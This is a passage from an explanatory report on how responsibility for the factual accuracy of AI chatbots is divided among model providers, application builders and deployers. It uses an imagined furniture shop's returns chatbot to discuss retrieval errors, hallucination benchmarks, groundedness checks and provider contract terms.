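# Who must check an AI product's facts: the model provider or the application builder?

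## Who makes an AI product, and where can a false answer come from?

Chatbots, search summaries and writing assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate replies to requests. Few companies train these models, but many more rent or download one to build a product, and other businesses buy that product for their customers to use. A false answer from a shop's chatbot can therefore start with any of several companies, and more than one of them could have caught it before the customer read it. Who should check the facts depends first on what each company does and how the product generates an answer.

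### The companies in the chain

A *model provider*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral, trains a general AI model and offers it to others through paid access or download. An *application builder* turns the model into a product for a particular use by writing the instructions, connecting the documents and designing the screen. The *deployer* is the business that offers the product to its customers or staff. A deployer may build the product itself if it has its own programmers. Otherwise it usually hires a contractor, which becomes the application builder and may buy some of the parts, such as a document search service. The *user* reads the answer and acts on it. The EU AI Act has its own legal definitions of these roles.

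An imaginary furniture shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about returns. It has no programmers, so it hires a small software firm, which rents a model from a large provider that has never heard of the shop. In March the shop cut its returns period from 60 days to 30, keeping 60 days only for members of its loyalty club. Its website still has an old page that lists 60 days for everyone.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to chart who supplies whom in the real industry. Starting from 36 model providers, they gathered more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their coverage is densest around the big providers and leaves out private deals, so a firm like the one in the example would probably not appear. They treat the chain as a network because one company often has several roles in it. OpenAI, for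 instance, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot.

Google combines even more of the work in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), these run on a customised version of its own Gemini model, together with its own search and ranking systems. Google is thus provider, builder and deployer at once, but it does not write the web pages that the summaries draw on. It also asks people outside the company to do some of the checking. Its guide for website owners asks them to check their pages for factual errors and to update them when information changes. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place.

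### Grounded answers and accurate answers

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This excludes wrong answers that the model gives while expressing doubt, which *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, classes as errors rather than hallucinations. Researchers have never settled whether the term should cover both false and unsupported statements. It used to mean text that departed from a supplied source, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how it came to cover anything false about the world as models grew more capable. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for separating the two meanings again, using "hallucination" for conflicts with the training data or the input and "factuality" for conflicts with the truth.

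The usual remedy for hallucination is *grounding*, which means giving a model chosen sources and basing its answer on them. The sources commonly come from *retrieval*, in which a program searches a document store for passages and adds them to the model's input. *Verification* is a separate step in which a machine or a person checks an answer before someone relies on it.

An answer is grounded if the supplied source supports it, and accurate if it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difference by treating an answer as a set of claims and comparing each claim with a reference text. An answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It is factually incorrect only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim, such as a date or a number, is untrue. A correct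 answer therefore becomes unfaithful, but stays factually correct, if it adds a true detail that the reference lacks.

Both of these tests rely on the reference being correct, which is reasonable for a research dataset with prepared answers but risky for a shop. Comparing an answer with its source cannot show that the source is out of date. If the chatbot uses the furniture shop's old page and tells an ordinary customer that she has 60 days, the answer is grounded but false. If it gave the true figure of 30 days, the answer would contradict the page and fail both tests.

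### One question, from search to screen

In November, a customer outside the loyalty club types, "My sofa came 40 days ago. Can I send it back?" The right answer is no.

By the time the customer asks her question, the software firm has collected the shop's documents, split them into short passages, and used a program to turn each passage into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The program converts her question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Another program reorders these passages by relevance and keeps the best few. The firm's software then combines its standing instructions, the chosen passages and the question into one text and sends it to the provider's model. The model generates a reply, which the firm's software formats and displays in the chat window.

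The customer reads: "Yes, you have 60 days." Five different faults could have put that sentence on her screen.

| Where the error enters | What went wrong at the shop | Who can see it | Who can repair it | Who learns of it from a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It received the right passages and gave ordinary customers the club's 60 days | The software firm, if it compares replies with passages | The provider, by further training; the firm can only switch models or add a check | The shop, then the firm; the provider only if the firm reports it |
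| The search | It found the club rule without the heading "For club members" | The software firm, in its logs | The software firm | The shop, then the firm |
| The source document | The old page was still in the document store | The shop, which knows its own policy | The shop | The shop |
| The instructions | An order to answer in one short sentence squeezed out the condition | Whoever wrote the instruction | The same company | The shop, then the firm |
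| The wording on screen | The reply gave both periods, but the phone display cut it off after the first | The firm, and anyone at the shop who tries the chatbot on a phone | The software firm | The shop, then the firm |

False answers can come from other parts of an AI product as well as the model, although public discussion of hallucination concentrates on the model. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a question-answering system on the pattern common in industry, much like the shop's, and asked it 3,108 English questions about documents from fields such as finance, law and medicine. An automatic classifier sorted the 832 wrong answers by the stage that caused them. It attributed 32.7% to the stage where the model writes the answer, 31.5% to the search, about 29% to the way the system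 had split the documents, and 7.1% to the reordering of passages. The model invented information in only 34 of the 832 answers. Far more often, in 178 cases, it misread passages it had been given. In one of these, the answer left out a defendant's sentence because the model had mixed up facts about two people.

*FAIR-RAG* (2025), a study of a different system, found similar shares, with 32.5% of errors coming from retrieval and 31.0% from generation. Neither set of figures transfers directly to a furniture shop. Leung and colleagues found no splitting errors on a dataset of hand-prepared passages, and the retrieval share in *FAIR-RAG* rose to 47% on simple trivia questions.

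Splitting a document can cause errors when it separates a statement from the words that identify its subject. In one example from Leung and colleagues, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the search misses the passage with the answer because it contains only "the country" and not the name. The shop's club rule would go wrong in the same way if it were separated from its heading. The model would repeat the 60 days given in the passage, with no sign that anything was wrong. Only the software firm can fix this, and it doesn't need the provider's help. When Leung and colleagues changed how their system split documents and let more passages through to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534.

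The old returns page is a harder case, and those percentages don't include it because Leung and colleagues did not count faults in the documents themselves. Here the search finds a relevant page and the model reports it correctly, but the customer still gets a false answer. The software firm might notice that two pages disagree, but it cannot know which one is in force unless the shop tells it. The shop may not know that the firm's program copied the old page.

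Instructions are the least visible part of the path. Builders write them in a *system prompt*, which is sent to the model with every question and takes precedence over what the user types. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the provider writes a foundation layer, companies further along the chain add their own without seeing what the others wrote, and the user sees none of it. Depending on the chain, "no single party is well-placed to understand the complete set of instructions". The paper's experiments measured social bias, so they do not show how often hidden instructions lead to factual errors, but its account of who can see which layer applies to any kind of error.

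A single line in a system prompt can do harm even when one company controls every layer of the product. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that this line had lowered the score on one of them by 3%. It withdrew the line four days after release, and says users' reports let it find this fault and two others. The line harmed the quality of code, not facts, but an instruction to be brief could just as easily make a model leave out the condition in a returns policy. Anthropic could test the whole prompt because it was both provider and builder, whereas the shop's software firm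 can experiment only with its own lines.

A correct reply can still mislead because of how it is displayed. Companies design and revise the display separately from the reply. For example, Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced changes to how Google shows links in its AI answers. The furniture shop's choices include whether the customer sees a link to the source page, whether that page carries a date, and how much of the reply fits on a phone. The provider sees none of these choices, and any record it has would show a reply that gave both periods correctly.

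### Tracing the complaint

Suppose the customer hires a van because of the answer and the shop refuses the sofa. She complains to the shop because it is the only company in the chain she knows by name. She may not know that AI wrote the reply; *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that people sometimes use AI without realising it.

The shop has her account, perhaps a transcript, and its own web pages, so it can recognise the answer as false at once and tell whether the old page caused the error. It cannot see which passages the search chose or what the instructions were. The software firm can see both if it kept its logs, but it does not know the returns policy well enough to notice a wrong answer before someone complains. The provider knows its model and its own layer of instructions, but has no reason to look at this conversation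 among the millions it handles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds the same pattern across AI supply chains. Knowledge of risks stays inside each company, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and a company may not know that it has created a risk.

Pooling the records would help, though perhaps less than expected. The classifier that Leung and colleagues built had the question, the correct answer, the source documents and the passages from every stage, but it traced the error to the same stage as human experts in only 57.8% of the 377 wrong answers the experts reviewed by hand. It tended to attribute errors to the model when the experts attributed them to the search. The experts found that about three quarters of the errors began before the model started writing its answer. Leung and colleagues expect the tracing to improve as models do. But they had the full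 record of a system they had built themselves, whereas in the furniture shop's case that record is split among three companies.

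## What can each party do to make answers accurate?

The model provider works on accuracy months before the furniture shop's customer types her question, and never sees the shop's returns policy. It can train the model to fabricate less, to keep to the passages it receives, and to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. The software firm and the shop control the documents, the search, and any check that runs before a reply reaches the screen. They can also test the chatbot on the shop's own questions, which the provider can't do.

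### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A provider first trains a model on text, and this stage alone produces some false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted closely to its training text will generate errors even if the text contains none. Their simplest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong at this stage. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A shop's returns period is the same sort of fact, because no pattern in the language helps predict whether it is 30 days or 60.

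Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the industry scores models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Providers want to do well on these tests, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

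Two models can have nearly the same accuracy but differ widely in how often they give wrong answers, because one leaves more questions unanswered. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of factuality tests from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models a search engine and 1,884 hard questions. Two older models, Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-4.1, answered 65.0% and 64.6% correctly. But Claude 4.1 Opus left 26.9% of the questions unanswered and GPT-4.1 only 3.7%, so Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4.1 about 32%. A builder who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

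The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*q* − *k*(1 − *q*).

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, a guess is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and that threshold rises to 75% at 3 points and 90% at 9 points. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence *t* should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3 points per mistake, Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored about 41 out of 100 on the search questions and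 GPT-4.1 about minus 31, although neither model was told of any penalty when it answered.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the product is for. If a correct chatbot answer saves the furniture shop 2 euros of staff time and a wrong one costs it 38 euros in refunds and apologies, a mistake loses 19 times what a correct answer saves, so the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. A quiz app could reasonably guess every time, but the provider sells the same model to both. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a general test cannot reflect the real harm in each application, so they would accept a somewhat arbitrary penalty as long as the test's instructions state it.

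That suggests a division of labour in which the provider trains the model to obey a confidence target and the builder writes the target into the prompt. Earlier researchers tried to train such a model, but it hallucinated at much the same rate whatever target it received. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to arithmetic in the training method. The method has a model answer the same question several times, scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's spread. Suppose two of four attempts are wrong and the other two are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0. With a penalty of 9, they are −9, −9, 0 and 0. After both steps, each set becomes −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the model cannot learn from the size of the penalty.

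He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and a few harshly scored questions can then dominate training. To prevent this, they shrank the scores at high targets, by more and more as training went on. The resulting model did respond to the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests.

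At the top setting, the model declined to answer half the questions, and its accuracy was still nine points below the 90% target. These were small research models, and larger commercial ones may do better. For now, a builder could use such a target to make a chatbot more cautious, but could not promise customers that 90% of its answers would be right.

Asking a model how sure it is gives a less dependable number. A model's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches the model's record, so that 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain are right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that four models stated in words was off by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while estimates the researchers had calibrated were off by 3 to 11. The stated figures still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, so they carry some information.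 But a software firm that printed "90% sure" beside each reply would often mislead the shop's customers.

It is uncertain how much these changes would reduce false answers in real products. The argument about scoring explains why guessing earns a model a higher score, but it doesn't measure how many of today's false answers come from that incentive. Changing the scoring also wouldn't fix errors caused by the shop's old returns page, because a model that has just read "60 days" on an official-looking page has good reason to be confident.

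### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for factual accuracy test two quite separate abilities: recalling facts from training and keeping to a supplied document.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, is the most demanding public test of recall. Models answer questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software, and may decline to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100, with no points deducted for declining. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Models score almost the same on the questions the firm keeps private as on the public ones, so there is little sign that providers have trained on the answers.

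The same page has a "hallucination rate", which buyers could misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. The share of questions Claude Fable 5.2 did not get right was 21%, and its two scores imply that roughly 12% of its answers were wrong, so its hallucination rate must be above half. It answers many questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. Third place, at 8%, went to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can do well on this measure by declining most of the questions it can't answer correctly. A low rate therefore shows that a model usually declines such questions, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer.

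Recall tests quickly become outdated once models can look things up. One example is SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one indisputable answer each. *HalluHard* (2026) estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty and notes that models with web search already score close to the ceiling this sets. A cleaned-up version, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 questions and allows no tools or context, according to *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on continued training of large models. That makes it a fair test of memory, but the furniture shop would rather its chatbot didn't answer from memory.

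The shop should care more about grounding. In the grounding part of the FACTS tests, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) from a field such as finance, retail, medicine or law. The model is told to answer a request that needs a long response, using only the document. Two other models judge the answer. It fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. It also fails if it is too vague to be useful, because a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing.

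In December 2025 the best grounding score was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The scoring is strict because an answer passes only if every claim in it is supported. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 98.5% chance of being supported, it passes 74% of the time. A three-claim reply from the shop's chatbot would pass about 96% of the time with the same chance per claim.

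For a builder, the overall leader in Cheng and colleagues' results matters less than how scores vary by task and model version. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on recall by 57% to 31%, but lost on grounding by 36% to 70%. Some newer models also did worse on grounding than their predecessors: Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% where GPT-5 had scored 69.6%. GPT-5's score may be slightly inflated, because it was one of the two judges and models tend to favour their own output. Even so, a software firm that lets the provider's latest model replace the old one without a fresh test risks less accurate answers.

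A common fault in business chatbots is supplying a figure that the document doesn't contain. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested models for this with 204 questions about a metric missing from a long text, and the results were published in August 2026. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented a figure. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 81.4% of the time. All three models now have successors, but the results show that leading models from the same year can differ widely in how often they invent figures.

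Providers also publish their own figures, but these are hard to compare. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that by late afternoon this figure had changed to 2%, and the previous model's rate had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told the magazine that its fixes were meant to give "our best estimate of available model performance". The new model looks better than the old one in both versions. But its estimated rate changed by about two points in an afternoon, so a builder shouldn't read much into a difference of that size between rival companies.

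The furniture shop can't use any of these scores to predict how its chatbot will handle the shop's own pages. The grounding tests give the model the right document, so they don't test search. They also count an answer as good if the document supports it, even if the document is wrong. *HalluHard* deliberately excludes retrieval errors and stale data from its definition of hallucination. For the search test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were unlikely to change in the next five years. This keeps the benchmark stable but excludes the kind of fact that changed at the shop in March. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) finds no benchmark that adequately covers drawing long answers from a collection of documents.

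So the builder has to write its own test. For the shop, the test is a list of real customer questions with answers that someone at the shop has confirmed. It includes several questions that the documents can't answer and several about rules that recently changed. The software firm runs the list after every change of model, instructions or search settings. The list needs to be long, because a chatbot that gets 100 questions out of 100 right could still have a true error rate as high as 3%. Ruling out an error rate above 1%, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about 300 questions with no mistakes.

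### Keeping the documents and the search in order

The easiest improvement is usually to the documents. The shop can name one person responsible for each policy, keep each rule on a single page, and give the date it takes effect. The software firm has to make sure that deleting or editing a page on the website also deletes or updates the copy in the chatbot's document store. In the example, the website and the document store were not connected in this way. The firm can also run a program that looks for pages that contradict each other and sends the shop a list to resolve.

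Next, the software firm can make the same kind of changes to the search that Leung and colleagues made. For the shop, the most useful step would be to store a heading such as "For club members" with every passage beneath it. The firm could also label passages by the type of customer they concern, and have the chatbot ask whether the customer belongs to the club before it searches. It can also set a minimum quality for search results, so that the chatbot replies "I can't find that" when there is no good match, instead of using the least bad passage. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to a search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model trained under all-or-nothing scoring will still guess when the search finds nothing.

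*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models given relevant passages still add unsupported details or contradict the text. This is why it makes sense to check the reply after the model has written it.

### Checking a reply against its sources

A *groundedness check* is an automatic test of whether the supplied passages support what an answer claims. Suppose the chatbot has drafted this reply: "You have 60 days to return your sofa, and we will collect it free of charge." The check splits the reply into two claims, one about the 60 days and one about free collection. It then compares each claim with the passages that the search supplied, usually with a second model that scores how well the text supports the claim. If every score is above a cut-off, the customer sees the reply. Otherwise, the software withholds the reply, has the model try again,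 or hands the customer to a person.

In this case the old page gives 60 days, but no passage mentions free collection, so the check blocks the reply. If the model generates a new reply without the collection claim, the customer will still read that she has 60 days.

The comparison step also raises false alarms. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026), between 79% and 86% of the claims in a system's answers were supported on four sets of questions, but only 67% on a fifth. The paper attributes the drop to the measurement, because answers in the fifth set were mostly short and numerical, and a small difference in units or a source from a different year could make a claim count as unsupported. A shop's replies are also short and full of numbers, so a strict check might well reject "a month" when the page has "30 days".

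Providers and specialist firms sell the parts for such a check. In 2024, Amazon added one to its Bedrock model service that scores how well a source supports a reply and how relevant the reply is to the question, and blocks replies that score below thresholds the customer sets. Google's cloud service offers a similar check that returns citations and a support score between 0 and 1, and the customer can choose how strong the support must be before the service cites a passage. Anthropic's citation feature, from 2025, instead attaches to each statement the exact sentences in the supplied document that the model drew on, and leaves the builder or the reader to judge whether they support the statement.

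In these products the provider supplies the score and the builder decides what to do with it. The builder can switch the check off or keep the default cut-off. Vectara, which sells search and answering systems to businesses, publishes a ranking of models that counts any summary scoring below 0.5 on its detection model as a hallucination. That cut-off is reasonable for ranking models, but a furniture shop can't tell from it how many bad replies a cut-off of 0.5 would let through on its own pages, and the company that built the detector can't know this either.

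To choose a cut-off for an automatic check, someone has to label a sample of real replies by hand and see which cut-off separates the good from the bad. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) does this for a simple check that looks for an answer's figures in the source and tests whether they add up. It chose the cut-off on about 15,000 human-labelled replies, then applied it unchanged to 2,700 others, so that the result wouldn't overstate the check's accuracy. A small firm won't have that many labelled replies, but even a few hundred would be better than accepting a default cut-off.

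Suppose the shop's chatbot drafts 10,000 answers a year, and the passages don't support 4% of them. At a given cut-off, the check catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest.

- Of 400 unsupported answers, the check stops 320 and lets 80 through.
- Of 9,600 supported answers, it lets 9,312 through and withholds 288.

The share of unsupported answers that customers see falls from 4% to about 0.9%. But the check also blocks 608 answers, nearly half of which were supported. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. A stricter setting might catch 90% of the unsupported answers but wrongly block 8% of the supported ones, so customers would still see 40 unsupported answers and 768 supported ones would be withheld.

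Real checkers can be much worse than the invented one. Before choosing the judges for their grounding test, Cheng and colleagues compared several models with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts here are calculated from the rates they published. The human raters found 68 responses ungrounded and 252 grounded. The two best judges were GPT-5, which caught 46 of the ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 69 of the grounded ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 33 and wrongly rejected 42. The table applies these two models' rates to the shop's 10,000 answers.

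| Check | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers wrongly blocked | Unsupported answers that pass | Supported answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 3% | 80 | 288 |
| Invented example, stricter cut-off | 90% | 8% | 40 | 768 |
| GPT-5, at its rates in the FACTS trial | 68% | 27% | 129 | 2,629 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, at its rates in the FACTS trial | 49% | 17% | 206 | 1,600 |

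The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a shop. Both models date from 2025, and they were judging long answers about long documents, where a single doubtful claim determines the verdict on the whole answer. Short replies about returns should be easier to check. But a vendor's claim that its check "catches 80% of hallucinations" means little unless the vendor also states the share of good answers it blocks and whose documents it was tested on.

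The old returns page adds errors that no cut-off can fix. Suppose that 200 of the 9,600 supported answers repeat its 60 days to customers outside the club. The check finds the 60 days on the page and counts these answers as supported. It withholds six of them by accident, as part of its usual 3%, and the other 194 reach customers. That is more than twice the 80 unsupported answers that the check misses, some of which may be true. A perfect groundedness check would stop all 400 unsupported answers but let through all 200 false ones from the old page.

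### Fixed replies, human review and logs

For a few subjects, such as refunds, injuries or legal rights, the shop may not want the model to write anything. The shop can draft a fixed reply and have the software show it whenever a question touches the subject, so the model can't drop a condition or add a promise. The main weakness is that the software may not recognise the subject. A simple word filter would have missed the customer who asked "Can I send it back?" because she didn't use the word "return" or "refund". Like any other document, a fixed reply can go out of date, so it too needs an owner and a date.

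People can review answers before or after the customer sees them. Reviewing every answer beforehand would defeat the purpose of a chatbot, but staff can take over the conversations that the check has blocked. In the invented example, they would take over 608 conversations a year, or about 12 a week, which a small shop could manage. At the GPT-5 judge's rates, they would take over nearly 2,900 a year.

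Review after the fact means reading a random sample of the answers that went out. In a sample of 200 from the invented example, a reviewer would find one or two unsupported answers and about four that repeat the old page. The software firm could spot the unsupported answers, but only the shop would notice the outdated ones.

All of this depends on records. For each answer, a useful log includes the question and the time, the passages and their dates, the instructions, the model version, the check's score, and the text as the customer saw it. The firm can then find out which stage failed and adjust the cut-off using real cases. When the shop discovers the old page, it can also use the log to find every customer who received an answer based on that page and write to them before they hire a van.

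### Tests of finished products

A test of the finished product checks the model, the documents, the search and the display together, as a customer uses them. In the best-known example, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, Stanford, 2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 questions. The tools could search the companies' large, carefully edited legal databases. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, which was better than GPT-4 without such a database but far short of what some of their marketing had promised. The versions tested are now out of date, but the result is still a warning for builders, because a furniture shop, for example, won't have documents as good as the ones these companies had.

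Newer legal tests are stricter about invented material. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Artificial Analysis now checks each piece of work against the task's source documents and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though giving no credit is milder than deducting points. Artificial Analysis also lists a customer-support test in which AI agents must search through a bank's large, untidy collection of documents, which is closer to the shop's situation. Both tests compare AI agents on set tasks and don't test a particular company's product with that company's own documents.

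*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported in September that major AI models had failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. A failure can be a refusal or a confident wrong figure, and the difference matters a lot to someone about to move their savings. The total also can't show how a bank's own chatbot would do with the bank's documents and a check on its replies.

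Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026 as its first report from a new benchmark of AI chatbots. If the same question can get a false answer one day and a true one the next, a single round of testing before launch isn't enough. The software firm should ask each question on its list several times, on different days, and treat one wrong answer as a fault even if the next is right.

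## What do model providers' terms and usage policies ask of builders?

The furniture shop's software firm must accept the provider's contract and usage policy before it can send a question to a rented model. The contract divides responsibility and money between the two companies. The usage policy lists what the firm may not build and which precautions it must take with riskier products. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate changes, but a small firm usually accepts the terms as written. Both documents also affect the shop and its customers, who sign nothing with the provider.

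Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Their contracts are older. The version of OpenAI's Services Agreement discussed here dates from May 2025. Anthropic's contract is dated 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

A builder that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines accepts a licence instead. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same year under the shorter MIT licence.

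### Who bears the risk of a false answer

OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether an output is accurate and appropriate for its purpose. The customer is the software firm that builds the application, because it holds the account. Large buyers see the same clause in the copy of the agreement on the website of Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government.

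Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the builder to decide, before using or sharing outputs, whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. The builder must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Anthropic (2024) had already set both duties, in the same words, for customers using Claude models through Google's cloud.

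Some builders pass the warning on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, a page from a contract database, lists three software agreements in which the builder's customer acknowledges Anthropic's warning, repeated almost word for word. In the furniture shop's case, the provider would tell the firm to check, the firm would tell the shop, and the shop would tell the woman with the sofa. She has the fewest means of checking and would probably look at the shop's website, where the old returns page also gives the false 60 days.

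Neither provider promises accuracy in return. OpenAI warrants that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes, but does not guarantee that their content will be accurate. Anthropic also does not warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free".

Asking the builder to check makes sense for the shop's documents, which the provider did not write. It is harder to justify for changes in the model. OpenAI may update its services periodically and has to notify customers only if an update "materially reduces" what the services can do. It is unclear whether the notice requirement would cover a drop in grounding like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 if it happened within a service the customer already used.

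An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another company's costs when an outsider sues it. Both providers indemnify builders against claims that an output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright, but not against claims over false statements. If the sofa customer sued the software firm over the 60 days, the firm would have to pay for its own defence.

OpenAI accepts part of the copyright risk for outputs, but under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, a builder loses this cover if it disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. OpenAI offers no similar cover for false statements, perhaps partly because it would be insuring errors in documents it can't correct, such as the old returns page.

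Builders also indemnify providers, though the two contracts differ on this. An OpenAI customer must cover OpenAI's costs from any third-party claim related to the customer's application or content. If the sofa customer sued OpenAI, the software firm would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, apparently even if the model had misread a correct page.

Anthropic's customers indemnify it only against claims related to data they supplied or to use that broke its rules. The shop's old page reaches the model as part of the input, so the firm would have to indemnify Anthropic against a claim about that page. But if the model had misread a correct page, the firm could argue that the claim was about the output, so it owed Anthropic nothing. This is probably the most important difference between the two contracts for a builder worried about the model's own mistakes.

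Both contracts cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the firm pays the provider 2 cents for each of the chatbot's 10,000 answers a year, the cap is 200 euros. That would cover about five wrong answers, since the shop loses 38 euros on each. The firm would first have to show that the provider was liable despite the disclaimers. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm could owe the provider far more than 200 euros if a customer sued over a false answer.

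| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apache 2.0 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate outputs | The customer alone | The customer, before using or sharing them | Whoever uses the model, at their own risk |
| Warranty of accuracy | None | None | None |
| Review by a qualified person | A licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement" in tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence | A qualified person must review each high-risk recommendation first | No rule |
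| What users must be told | No general accuracy warning, but builders may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials | That they are dealing with AI, and that they should check facts independently | Nothing |
| Indemnity for the builder | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | None |
| Cap on the provider's liability | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | No liability unless the law requires it |

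The large cloud companies divided responsibility in much the same way in 2025. Amazon told customers to evaluate outputs for accuracy. It also required human oversight, testing and other safeguards from customers who used its AI services for "consequential decisions", which included legal, financial and medical advice. Google's December 2024 policy barred automated decisions that seriously harm a person's rights in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, unless a human supervised them. Microsoft's code of conduct asked builders for meaningful human oversight and thorough testing. All three companies offered to cover customers against copyright claims over outputs, but not against claims that an output was false.

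### When a qualified person must review the output

The contracts leave the builder to decide how to check most answers. The usage policies are stricter about a few fields where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists 11 high-risk areas. Three of them cover advice:

- In law, the rule covers advice to individuals about their rights, obligations or liability, or about what to do in a specific legal matter. It also covers legal documents prepared for them to sign or file.
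- In medicine, it covers diagnosis, treatment and doses, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results.
- In finance, it covers personalised recommendations about specific investment products, and help with a person's own taxes.

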